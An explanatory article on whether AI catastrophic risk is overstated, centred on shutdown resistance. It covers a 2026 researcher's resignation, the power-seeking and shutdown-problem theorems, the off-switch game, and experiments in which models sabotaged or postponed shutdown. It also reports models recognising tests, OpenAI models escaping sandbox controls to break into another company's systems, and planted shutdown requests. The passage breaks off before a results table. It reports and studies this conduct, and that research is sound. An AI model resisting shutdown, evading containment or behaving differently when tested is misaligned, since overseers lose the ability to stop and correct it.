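# Is AI catastrophic risk overstated or understated? The dispute over shutdown resistance and the claims of AI companies and governments

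## What exactly is in dispute?

AI catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, such as mass deaths. Researchers, executives, officials and critics disagree about how large the risk is. They also disagree about whether AI companies and the governments that oversee them describe it accurately. Some accuse them of exaggerating the danger, others of hiding it. Much of the argument is about whether AI models resist attempts to switch them off, because a dangerous system poses much less risk if people can reliably stop it.

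The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. In the thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) and "gambling with our lives". He added that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

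Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match what people want. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

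Commentators disagreed about how to interpret Hubinger's reply. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, took it as plain honesty from the person responsible for the work. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, called it a move that no public relations team would have approved. Others saw deliberate fear marketing, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted, because Anthropic was weeks away from a planned stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Richard Seymour made the marketing case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that to say a technology could end humanity is also to say that it deserves a huge share of society's money. Yet Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and on his argument a sincere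 warning can still work as an advertisement.

Coxon and Hubinger made narrower claims than many people heard. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do is hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Anthropic's official position is consistent with this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), for which Hubinger was an internal reviewer, rated the risk that the company's deployed models would autonomously contribute to a catastrophe as very low. By August 2026 the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk to "low",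 according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). That rating is compatible with "more than 10%" because "low" describes existing models, while the higher figure covers a decade of models that mostly do not exist yet.

Neither man's post mentions a model that refused to shut down. Shutdown resistance becomes relevant when someone asks how a computer program could kill people who are able to turn it off. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu immediately responded to the warnings by renewing a push for an AI "kill switch".

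### From language model to agent

Engineers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, which is Coxon's field, a neural network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to bring its predictions closer to the real text. Post-training then makes this predictor useful. People or automated checks score the model's answers, and further adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that current models have been trained to coordinate on tasks, write down their progress and be extremely persistent. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour line by line at any stage, so developers have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

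An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes this as a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a description of the goal and the current situation and requests the next action. The program carries out that action, records the result, and repeats the process. Millions of software developers use such agents every day without alarm. Newport is alarmed only by agents that combine hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few checks on which commands the program will execute, and days of running unsupervised.

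The loop also shows how shutdown resistance could happen in practice. If the program executes whatever the model proposes, the model can propose editing the file that would end the run. Shutdown resistance here means any behaviour by an AI system that prevents, delays or undermines an attempt to switch it off, whatever the cause. Self-preservation is a stronger notion because it requires the system to keep itself running because it values its own continuation, not just because it wants to finish a task. Seymour objects in Jacobin that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. If that is correct, it counts against self-preservation. It does not count against shutdown resistance, since a thermostat that keeps the heating on after someone has pressed "off" is a problem even if it has no goals.

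### Four claims

In public, people tend to argue about four claims as if they were one: that AI models try to resist shutdown, that they could succeed, that success would be catastrophic, and that companies and governments describe all of this accurately.

The claim that models try to resist shutdown is about propensity, meaning how often they attempt it. Researchers study this by putting models in situations where they face shutdown and counting how often they resist. One difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Coxon called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

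Whether models could succeed in resisting shutdown is a question of capability, and the answer depends as much on the defences around a system as on the system itself. Two expert surveys of the field distinguish this capability from the propensity to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates the ability to undermine human control from how often and why systems use that ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss of control requires both the relevant capabilities and a propensity to use them. It defines loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By that definition, an agent that evades one shutdown command but stops at the next has resisted shutdown without causing loss of control.

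The dispute also concerns severity. Catastrophic risk covers very large harm, while existential risk covers only human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People often switch between the two. Lambert complains that speakers use "existential" to mean very different things, but credits Hubinger with at least being clear. The informal term p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is similarly vague when the speaker does not say what counts as doom.

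For the route that runs through shutdown resistance, the probabilities multiply:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(a system tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries) × P(catastrophe, if it succeeds)

Someone who gives each of the three steps a 50% chance gets 12.5%, close to Hubinger's figure, while someone who agrees about the first two steps but gives the last a one-in-a-thousand chance gets 0.025%. Hubinger did not derive the figure this way; the arithmetic only shows how much one disagreement can change the result. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, which would not require a machine to resist anything.

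Some people accept one of these claims and reject the next. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon treats that as a warning shot. Lambert accepts that the models used unexpected skills to get around the intended path and thinks AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure are worth debating, but considers complete extinction too unlikely to discuss. Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but regards the most loosely supervised ones as a hazard that companies are recklessly making worse.

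Both of these critics also treat the size of the danger and the honesty of the companies as separate questions. In their view, AI companies can exaggerate the risk of extinction while neglecting ordinary security failures. Whether AI risk is overstated or understated therefore depends on which danger is meant.

### Overstated compared with what?

Whether a statement is overstated also depends on the evidence it is judged against. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, judged Coxon's warning by the public evidence and faulted him for offering no emails, screenshots or specific examples of companies ignoring danger. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors; his concern was what the pressure to race would do later. But companies also have evidence that the public lacks. Axios pointed out that they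 work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on future ones months ahead. A statement can therefore go beyond what outsiders know and still fit what insiders know. This makes the warning hard to check, which is a reason to want disclosure but not a reason to believe the warning.

The same standard applies to claims that the risk is low. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR did not need to show that the risk was high, because a claim can be true even when the evidence offered for it is inadequate.

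A second standard is what the speaker privately believes. Accusations of hype often imply that companies exaggerate what they believe. Coxon alleged the reverse, that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. If both are right, the companies' public statements understate their leaders' beliefs, though those beliefs may themselves be exaggerated. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he gains nothing from a higher valuation there, though he told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI. This is some evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be mistaken. Lambert, who vouches for Coxon's good faith, thinks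 that life inside the labs distorts people's sense of technical progress.

The last standard is what eventually happens, which is nearly useless for judging forecasts of extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 1%. They gave survival 90% and 99%, so if humanity survives, the result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Extinction would favour the first by a factor of ten, but nobody would be left to record it. Predictions of events short of extinction are easier to test. According to International Business Times, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. People will be able to check, although the word "could" means the prediction would not be clearly wrong if things were still under control.

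Audience size measures none of these things. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief, whether true or false, that comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it.

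### The main camps

Coxon and Hubinger both think extinction is a real possibility, but they disagree about whether a worried researcher should keep working at a lab. Anthropic said in a statement to City AM, reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that it has always been open about "unprecedented risks" and would support a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace releases.

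Critics were already faulting the companies for opposing reasons before Coxon resigned, as The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) described in June. David Sacks, who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued similarly. Such an outcome, in which firms shape the rules that govern them, is called regulatory capture. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry, said the companies' talk of slowing down looked to him like marketing ahead of their share sales. The Stop AI movement, which fears the technology itself, called the companies' commitments empty words.

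Lambert and Newport are among those who expect serious harm but not extinction. Some security specialists, including Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits, see the incidents so far as security failures and told Hall that better security practice may be a more achievable first step. Governments have no common position either. Several US senators called for new rules, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", as Constantin reported.

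## Why would an AI system resist being switched off?

The oldest argument is that a system can't reach its goal if it is switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give a system reason to seek the same means. A system that books flights and a system that looks for cancer drugs will both fail if someone turns them off halfway. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Money, computing power and information also help with nearly any goal. So does preventing changes to the goal, because a system with a new goal will stop working on the old one.

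The argument applies only to a system that takes its own shutdown into account and can do something about it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from Google's DeepMind that meets neither condition. MuZero has no information about the people who could turn it off and no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. An agent that can read and edit the files on its own machine may meet both conditions, and it does not need feelings to do so. Thornley points out that anyone who objects to the words "knows" and "wants" can read them as "acts as if it knows" and "acts as if it wants".

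In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, and the second is that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. The first is hard to deny, but the second does not follow from it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Likewise, an AI system could have a reason to stay on and still let people switch it off, if it gave enough weight to their ability to do so. The likelihood of resistance therefore depends a good deal on how common such reasons to stay on are, and how strong they are compared with whatever else the system values.

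### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) counted goals to try to settle how commonly they favor staying on. As a small example, suppose an agent can switch off, or stay on and later settle in any one of three other end states. Its goal assigns a value to each of the four end states. If each value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties do not occur, each state is equally likely to have the highest value. Switching off is then best for 25% of goals and staying on is best for 75%. With nine other end states, staying on is best for 90% of goals, and with n of them the share is n/(n + 1). The calculation does not assume that the agent values its own existence. Staying on is best more often because it leads to more of the possible end states.

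The theorem does not depend on one particular distribution. An agent that values "off" at 10 and three other states, A, B and C, at 3, 2 and 0 will switch off. Those four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the 10 in 6 of them, and another state gets it in the other 18, so the agent avoids shutdown in those. Any four different numbers give the same split. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. Their result covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward in environments where shutdown is a state with no exit and several other resting places are available. For any reward function, at least half of its reassignments, and usually more, make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

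The video game Pac-Man, with its normal scoring replaced by arbitrary rewards, illustrates why an AI system might resist being switched off. If the player runs into a ghost, the game ends on a single final screen. Moving in any other direction keeps thousands of possibilities open, so staying alive is the better choice under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the real score.

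Turner and colleagues call this behaviour power-seeking, in a technical sense. They define the power of a state as the value an agent can expect to get from it, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, because it takes the better one. By that definition, an agent has more power if it stays on than if it switches off, whether or not it wants to rule over anything.

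The original proof covers only agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Real systems rarely meet these conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result to any decision procedure that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function they were trained on, insofar as they optimise that function. Whether language models optimise their training reward is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle.

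### Who draws the goals?

The 75% in the small case comes entirely from the assumption that all four values have the same source. If developers instead train the agent to give "off" the highest value whenever someone asks it to stop, and the training works nine times out of ten, staying on is best in at most 10% of cases, no matter how many other end states there are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some reassignments of reward may be more likely in practice than others.

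Thorstad shows how much the count depends on how the options are described. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland adds 100 end states to the small case, an agent with randomly drawn goals prefers one of the original three only 3 times in 103, or about 3%. A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then developers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad finds this reply sensible, but accepting it means abandoning the method of counting states, which was the reason for thinking that "off" is at a disadvantage.

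Thorstad also doubts that reassigning an agent's goals reveals anything about that particular agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would give him many more ways to be a criminal. This doesn't make it likely that he could easily have become one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. He thinks a capable system with reasonably good training is in a similar position.

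This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about the risk itself because it assumes that training succeeds. Part of Thorstad's evidence that it will is a conversation in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Thorstad is right that the standard examples of training gone wrong involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. But a model's answer to a moral question is poor evidence of what it will do many steps into a task, and in some experiments models have interfered with a shutdown despite instructions to allow it.

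Thorstad's remaining objection is to the step from shutdown resistance to catastrophe, which would require agents that pursue a goal so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, as Thorstad reports, also finds that very capable agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that such agents will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what they want. An agent could block its off switch without trying to disempower anyone, so these points bear on how severe the consequences would be and much less on whether it would resist.

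*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a modest version of the thesis. Tarsney imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly generated goals, with no outcome favoured or ruled out in advance. Each situation offers the agent a range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney proves that if one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the situation with the larger range. If the larger range extends the smaller in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even run a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

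Survival roughly fits this description. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from its doing nothing. An agent that survives could get about the same lottery by doing nothing, and could also choose others. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. It is more idealised when people are trying to switch the agent off, because to survive, the agent must first block their command, and doing nothing afterwards does not undo that. If the agent's goals include people being able to stop it, resisting works against that goal, and the model of survival leaves this out.

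Real choices also nearly always involve trade-offs, so one option rarely offers everything another does. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face, so the thesis predicts nothing in many situations. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Even then, a default tendency is dangerous only if developers cannot be confident before release that training has removed it. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether that confidence will be hard to gain.

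### The off-switch game

If training can shape what a system values, developers could try to give it values that lead it to accept being switched off. One proposal is a system that tries to do what people want but is uncertain what that is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game, which *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) restates and extends. In the game, a system considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow the action or switch the system off. The system and the person receive the same payoff, which is zero if the system is off.

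Suppose the system believes that its action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now let the person err with probability e, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one:

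Value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting beats acting as long as e is below 0.4, which is also the system's estimate of the probability that the action is bad. More generally, if the system gives its action a probability p of being good and the payoffs stay the same, waiting beats acting exactly when e is less than 1 − p. The system therefore does better by asking a person only when it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

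A system that is certain an action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person's approval. If acting is worth 10 and the person errs with probability e, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), which is never more than 10. A system that is 99% confident waits only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. This is true whether or not the confidence is justified, so a confident but mistaken system will go ahead in exactly the cases where the person's veto would have been most useful.

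Agrawal and colleagues use a more realistic model of human error, in which people often get close calls wrong but seldom make mistakes when the stakes are obvious. The system's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is. The system defers to the person when the size of μ is at most σ²/(2β). With σ = 10 and β = 5, it defers if the expected benefit or harm is at most 10. If it learns more and σ falls to 5, the limit drops to 2.5. A system could therefore become less willing to defer as it learns more about what people want.

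All of this depends on the system and the person sharing a payoff. The system has reason to wait for the person's decision because it values what the person wants, and the decision carries information about that. A system with some other goal would learn nothing useful from being switched off. The game therefore describes a system that would accept correction, if someone can build it, but gives no reason to expect that current training methods will produce one.

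An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or switch it off. Agrawal and colleagues show that systems which are each corrigible alone can fail to be so when they share a decision. In their example, two countries' AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act, wait for human approval or switch off. The payoffs are as follows, with the first system's listed first:

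| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so on its own it is corrigible. If both are running and both wait, each gets 6 and neither gains by changing. But if each expects the other to act, each expects 2 from waiting and 3 from acting, so both act and get 3. With these numbers, each system will wait only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will wait.

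Agrawal and colleagues chose the payoffs to make the point, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not that it is likely. The example involves rival countries with different interests, but the failure can also occur without rivalry. In their general model, where all parties receive the same payoff, agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible as a group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In several cases where the values combine differently, the group is not corrigible. Human error also matters, because if the person always chose the best option, waiting would never leave an agent worse off.

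### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley starts from what a useful system must be like, so his argument does not need to assume that goals are drawn at random. The shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

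In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one, and that the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7, trying to prevent a press 9.4 and trying to cause one 4.6, so the agent will try to prevent a press. An agent that values shutting down more than carrying on will try to cause one, which is also a problem because people lose control of the button either way. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of an outcome it prefers, and has no objection to tampering as such.

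This result would not apply to an agent that did not care whether anyone pressed the button, but the second theorem shows why such indifference is hard to combine with usefulness. Imagine an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short run or a long run and find between zero and five facts in either, which makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when runs are the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three. It prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three, so it must also prefer the long run with four to the short run with three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. This means that at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference about how long it runs in at least 30.

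Thornley's third theorem shows that an agent can have reason to interfere with its shutdown button even when doing so means giving up something it values. A fact-finding agent with any patience should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Given some plausible further assumptions, it will then give up the 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it finding the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful for long projects.

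Thornley thinks that training the agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button can be only part of a solution. Developers might penalise the agent for blocking access to the button until it reliably stopped doing so, and still not know whether it had learned a general aversion to interfering or only an aversion to the methods they had penalised. With only the narrower aversion, it could still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one or make a copy of itself that ignores the button. Even a general aversion might be too weak if the agent later came across an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

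For each condition in the theorems, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would keep the agent safe to switch off. Thornley finds no condition where both answers are clearly yes. One candidate for violation is completeness, the requirement that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley has been exploring agents that lack it. Such an agent would prefer more facts to fewer when runs are the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Others have suggested making agents impatient, but that makes them less useful.

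Thorstad observes that many arguments in this area assume that AI agents have goals and optimise them, which is not obvious. This doubt applies to these theorems, although Thorstad's complaints about counting goals do not. If a language model's choices vary with the wording of its instructions, it may not have the stable preferences that the theorems require. It might then resist shutdown less consistently than they imply, but the same inconsistency would make its good behaviour harder to rely on.

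### Rewarding finished tasks

A simpler explanation is that post-training favours a general habit of removing whatever stops the model from finishing a task. This habit requires neither long-range planning nor consistent preferences. Over many thousands of tasks, the model encounters missing files, crashed programs and failed commands, and the attempts that get around these problems score highest. A shutdown halfway through a task has the same effect on the score as a crash. Unless the training also includes cases where stopping on request scores as high as finishing, it does not teach the model to treat shutdowns and crashes differently.

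Engineers at Palisade Research, which tests whether models resist shutdown, think the cause is more likely a drive to complete the assigned task than a will to survive, even in models explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, according to ScienceAlert. Gulf News' *AI models may be developing a real-life 'survival instinct' that troubles engineers* describes the same mechanism, in which remaining operational may become part of how a model achieves its mission. This explanation fits what developers are known to reward, including the persistence that Lambert described, but that does not prove it. It also suggests rewarding models for stopping as a remedy, though Thornley's worry about how far such training would generalise applies here too.

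Russell now also argues, in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, that training on human writing produces "imitation humans". The people who wrote the text wanted to stay alive and gain power, he reasons, so a system that learns to imitate them is likely to end up with the same objectives. He says that tests have already shown a very strong instinct for self-preservation. In the tests he mentions, a model faces being switched off and acts to prevent it. These results do not establish such an instinct, because a model could do the same in order to finish its task.

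Tests could, in principle, distinguish the two explanations. If a model resists because its work is unfinished, the resistance should disappear once the task is complete or the model is clearly told that shutdown takes priority. Some resistance should remain even then if the model is imitating people's wish to live.

### The biological objection

Yann LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire for control. He argues that the urge to dominate evolved in animals that competed to survive and reproduce. No comparable process shaped AI systems, so in his view people who expect a machine to have this urge are projecting their own nature onto it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that stories of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

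Peter Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, made a related argument in The Conversation in September 2026, which the Romanian news site Digi24 retells. He was responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has called survival the most fundamental goal of any agent. Marshall replies that evolution is a historical process in which traits that help survival become more common over generations, and that it does not give an individual rabbit the goal of staying alive. Even when no fox is chasing it, a rabbit breathes, digests, fights off infection and, every few days, rebuilds the lining of its gut from the food that the lining absorbs. Marshall argues that staying alive consists of this activity. An AI system does not sustain itself in this way, because other people build and maintain the equipment it runs on, so he does not consider its running or being off comparable to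 being alive or dead.

These are good objections to the claim that AI systems would have a survival instinct merely because they are agents, or want to dominate merely because they are intelligent. They also help explain why a result about avoiding shutdown does not by itself show that an AI system would try to take over the world. But Omohundro and Bostrom did not rely on an inherited instinct. In the small case with four end states, the agent has no urges, and staying on is still best for 75% of randomly drawn goals. Thornley's fact-finding agent interferes with the button because its goal is to find facts. A training process that rewards finished work is enough to produce a habit of working around interruptions.

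Marshall's comparison does affect the mathematics in one place. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state with no exit, like death, but people can turn a computer back on. A system that expects to resume its task after a pause loses some time and perhaps little else, so it has less reason to resist. If people intend to replace the system or give it a different goal, it has as much reason to resist as if the shutdown were permanent.

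Russell's argument is harder for LeCun to answer, because Russell accepts that the drive to survive came from evolution but adds that models could pick it up from what people have written. Marshall could still say that such a model was only reproducing the behaviour of living things and had nothing of its own at stake. As with Seymour's thermostat, that would be a reason to doubt that the model was trying to preserve itself, but not that it resisted shutdown, which Marshall accepts can be dangerous without any wish to survive.

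## What have shutdown experiments shown, and what explains the results?

Palisade Research reported that some AI models would sabotage a shutdown that would interrupt them partway through a set of maths problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, built a similar test to see whether this resistance disappears when a model has finished its work or is told to put shutdown first. The team ran the test first on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

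The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. Along with the third problem came a notice that the next request would shut down the machine. Complying therefore meant failing the task, because the model had not yet submitted anything. The team then varied the instructions and the timing of the notice, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
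|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn that a shutdown notice may come and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions give shutdown priority over everything else and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model also learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the notice comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

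The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately made the next request. The team counted anything else as non-compliance, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early, so the other 93% of runs were not all sabotage. Some failures were misunderstandings. The model sometimes did nothing because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown, which is why the clearer instructions also explained how to comply.

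Gemini writes out its reasoning before it acts, so the team could read what led up to each failure. In runs with an advance warning, every failure followed a statement that the model had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions, and in 89% of the much smaller number that followed a warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. A member of the team compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears an announcement that picking up a key will end the game early may well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

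The team also ran the last three versions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, and with none in 500, below about 0.6%. Those limits apply only to this test. The team did not claim that its instructions would work elsewhere, and Palisade's own clarified wording worked less well in the team's version of the test.

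The team concluded that too many other factors could produce the same behaviour for the test to be good evidence of a survival drive. It left open the possibility that the models have a mild preference for staying on, but the results show that in these three models any such preference was too weak to override a clear instruction. The team was still concerned about accidents, because a user cannot foresee every situation in which an agent might misread what it is supposed to do.

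### Does the reason for resisting matter?

The public discussion that followed was more about whether the results were reassuring than about the results themselves. A member of the DeepMind team distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task is. The team member thought the narrow kind explained everything in the experiment. The general kind might also exist, but the experiment gave no evidence of it.

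A critic replied that the distinction makes little difference to the danger. A system with no lasting goals or sense of self can still work out in each session that staying on would help with its current goal, and it will then behave much like a system with a lasting goal of surviving. The critic also thought that a clear instruction to allow shutdown worked only because instructions influence today's models more than this reasoning does, and expected the reasoning to become more compelling as companies train models on longer tasks. Such an instruction also doesn't cover the many other unwanted actions that could help a system reach its goal.

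The team member's main concern was who controls the goal. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, the instructions can also set limits that take priority over the goal, such as never doing anything its creators would object to if they fully understood it. On this view, much of the difficulty of alignment is that people don't know how to give a system specific goals and limits, so the problem becomes a good deal easier if plain language is enough. The team member was much more worried about a model with its own goal that it carries from one situation to the next, because such a model might ignore the limits.

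Someone then asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent, with no mention of shutdown, would have been enough. The team member thought not, because a model in such a strange situation cannot infer what the user intends. This partly supports the critic, since it means people have to anticipate a problem before they can rule it out. But if models resist shutdown because they infer people's intent incorrectly, resistance should decline as they get better at inferring it, whereas the critic expects resistance to grow. Researchers could test this by giving successive models only the general instruction and measuring whether the rate of resistance rises or falls.

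### What newer models do

The most extensive results on newer models come from ordinary programming work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and tested how seven models responded. Elliott Thornley, whose theorems about the shutdown problem appear above, is a co-author. The study used 50 tasks from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten insertion points per recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from an authorised operator.

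Overall, the models failed to comply with an order to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work through a command line. On SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions, the figure was 1.4%. In these cases, the model postponed stopping, refused or carried on working. That is much milder than sabotage, although an agent that keeps working after such an order could still do damage.

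Biyani and colleagues also ran the two sets of benchmark tasks with no signature check, so that the request arrived as plain text from an unknown source. In a further test, they planted a shutdown request in data that the model read during its work, where the right response is to ignore it. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

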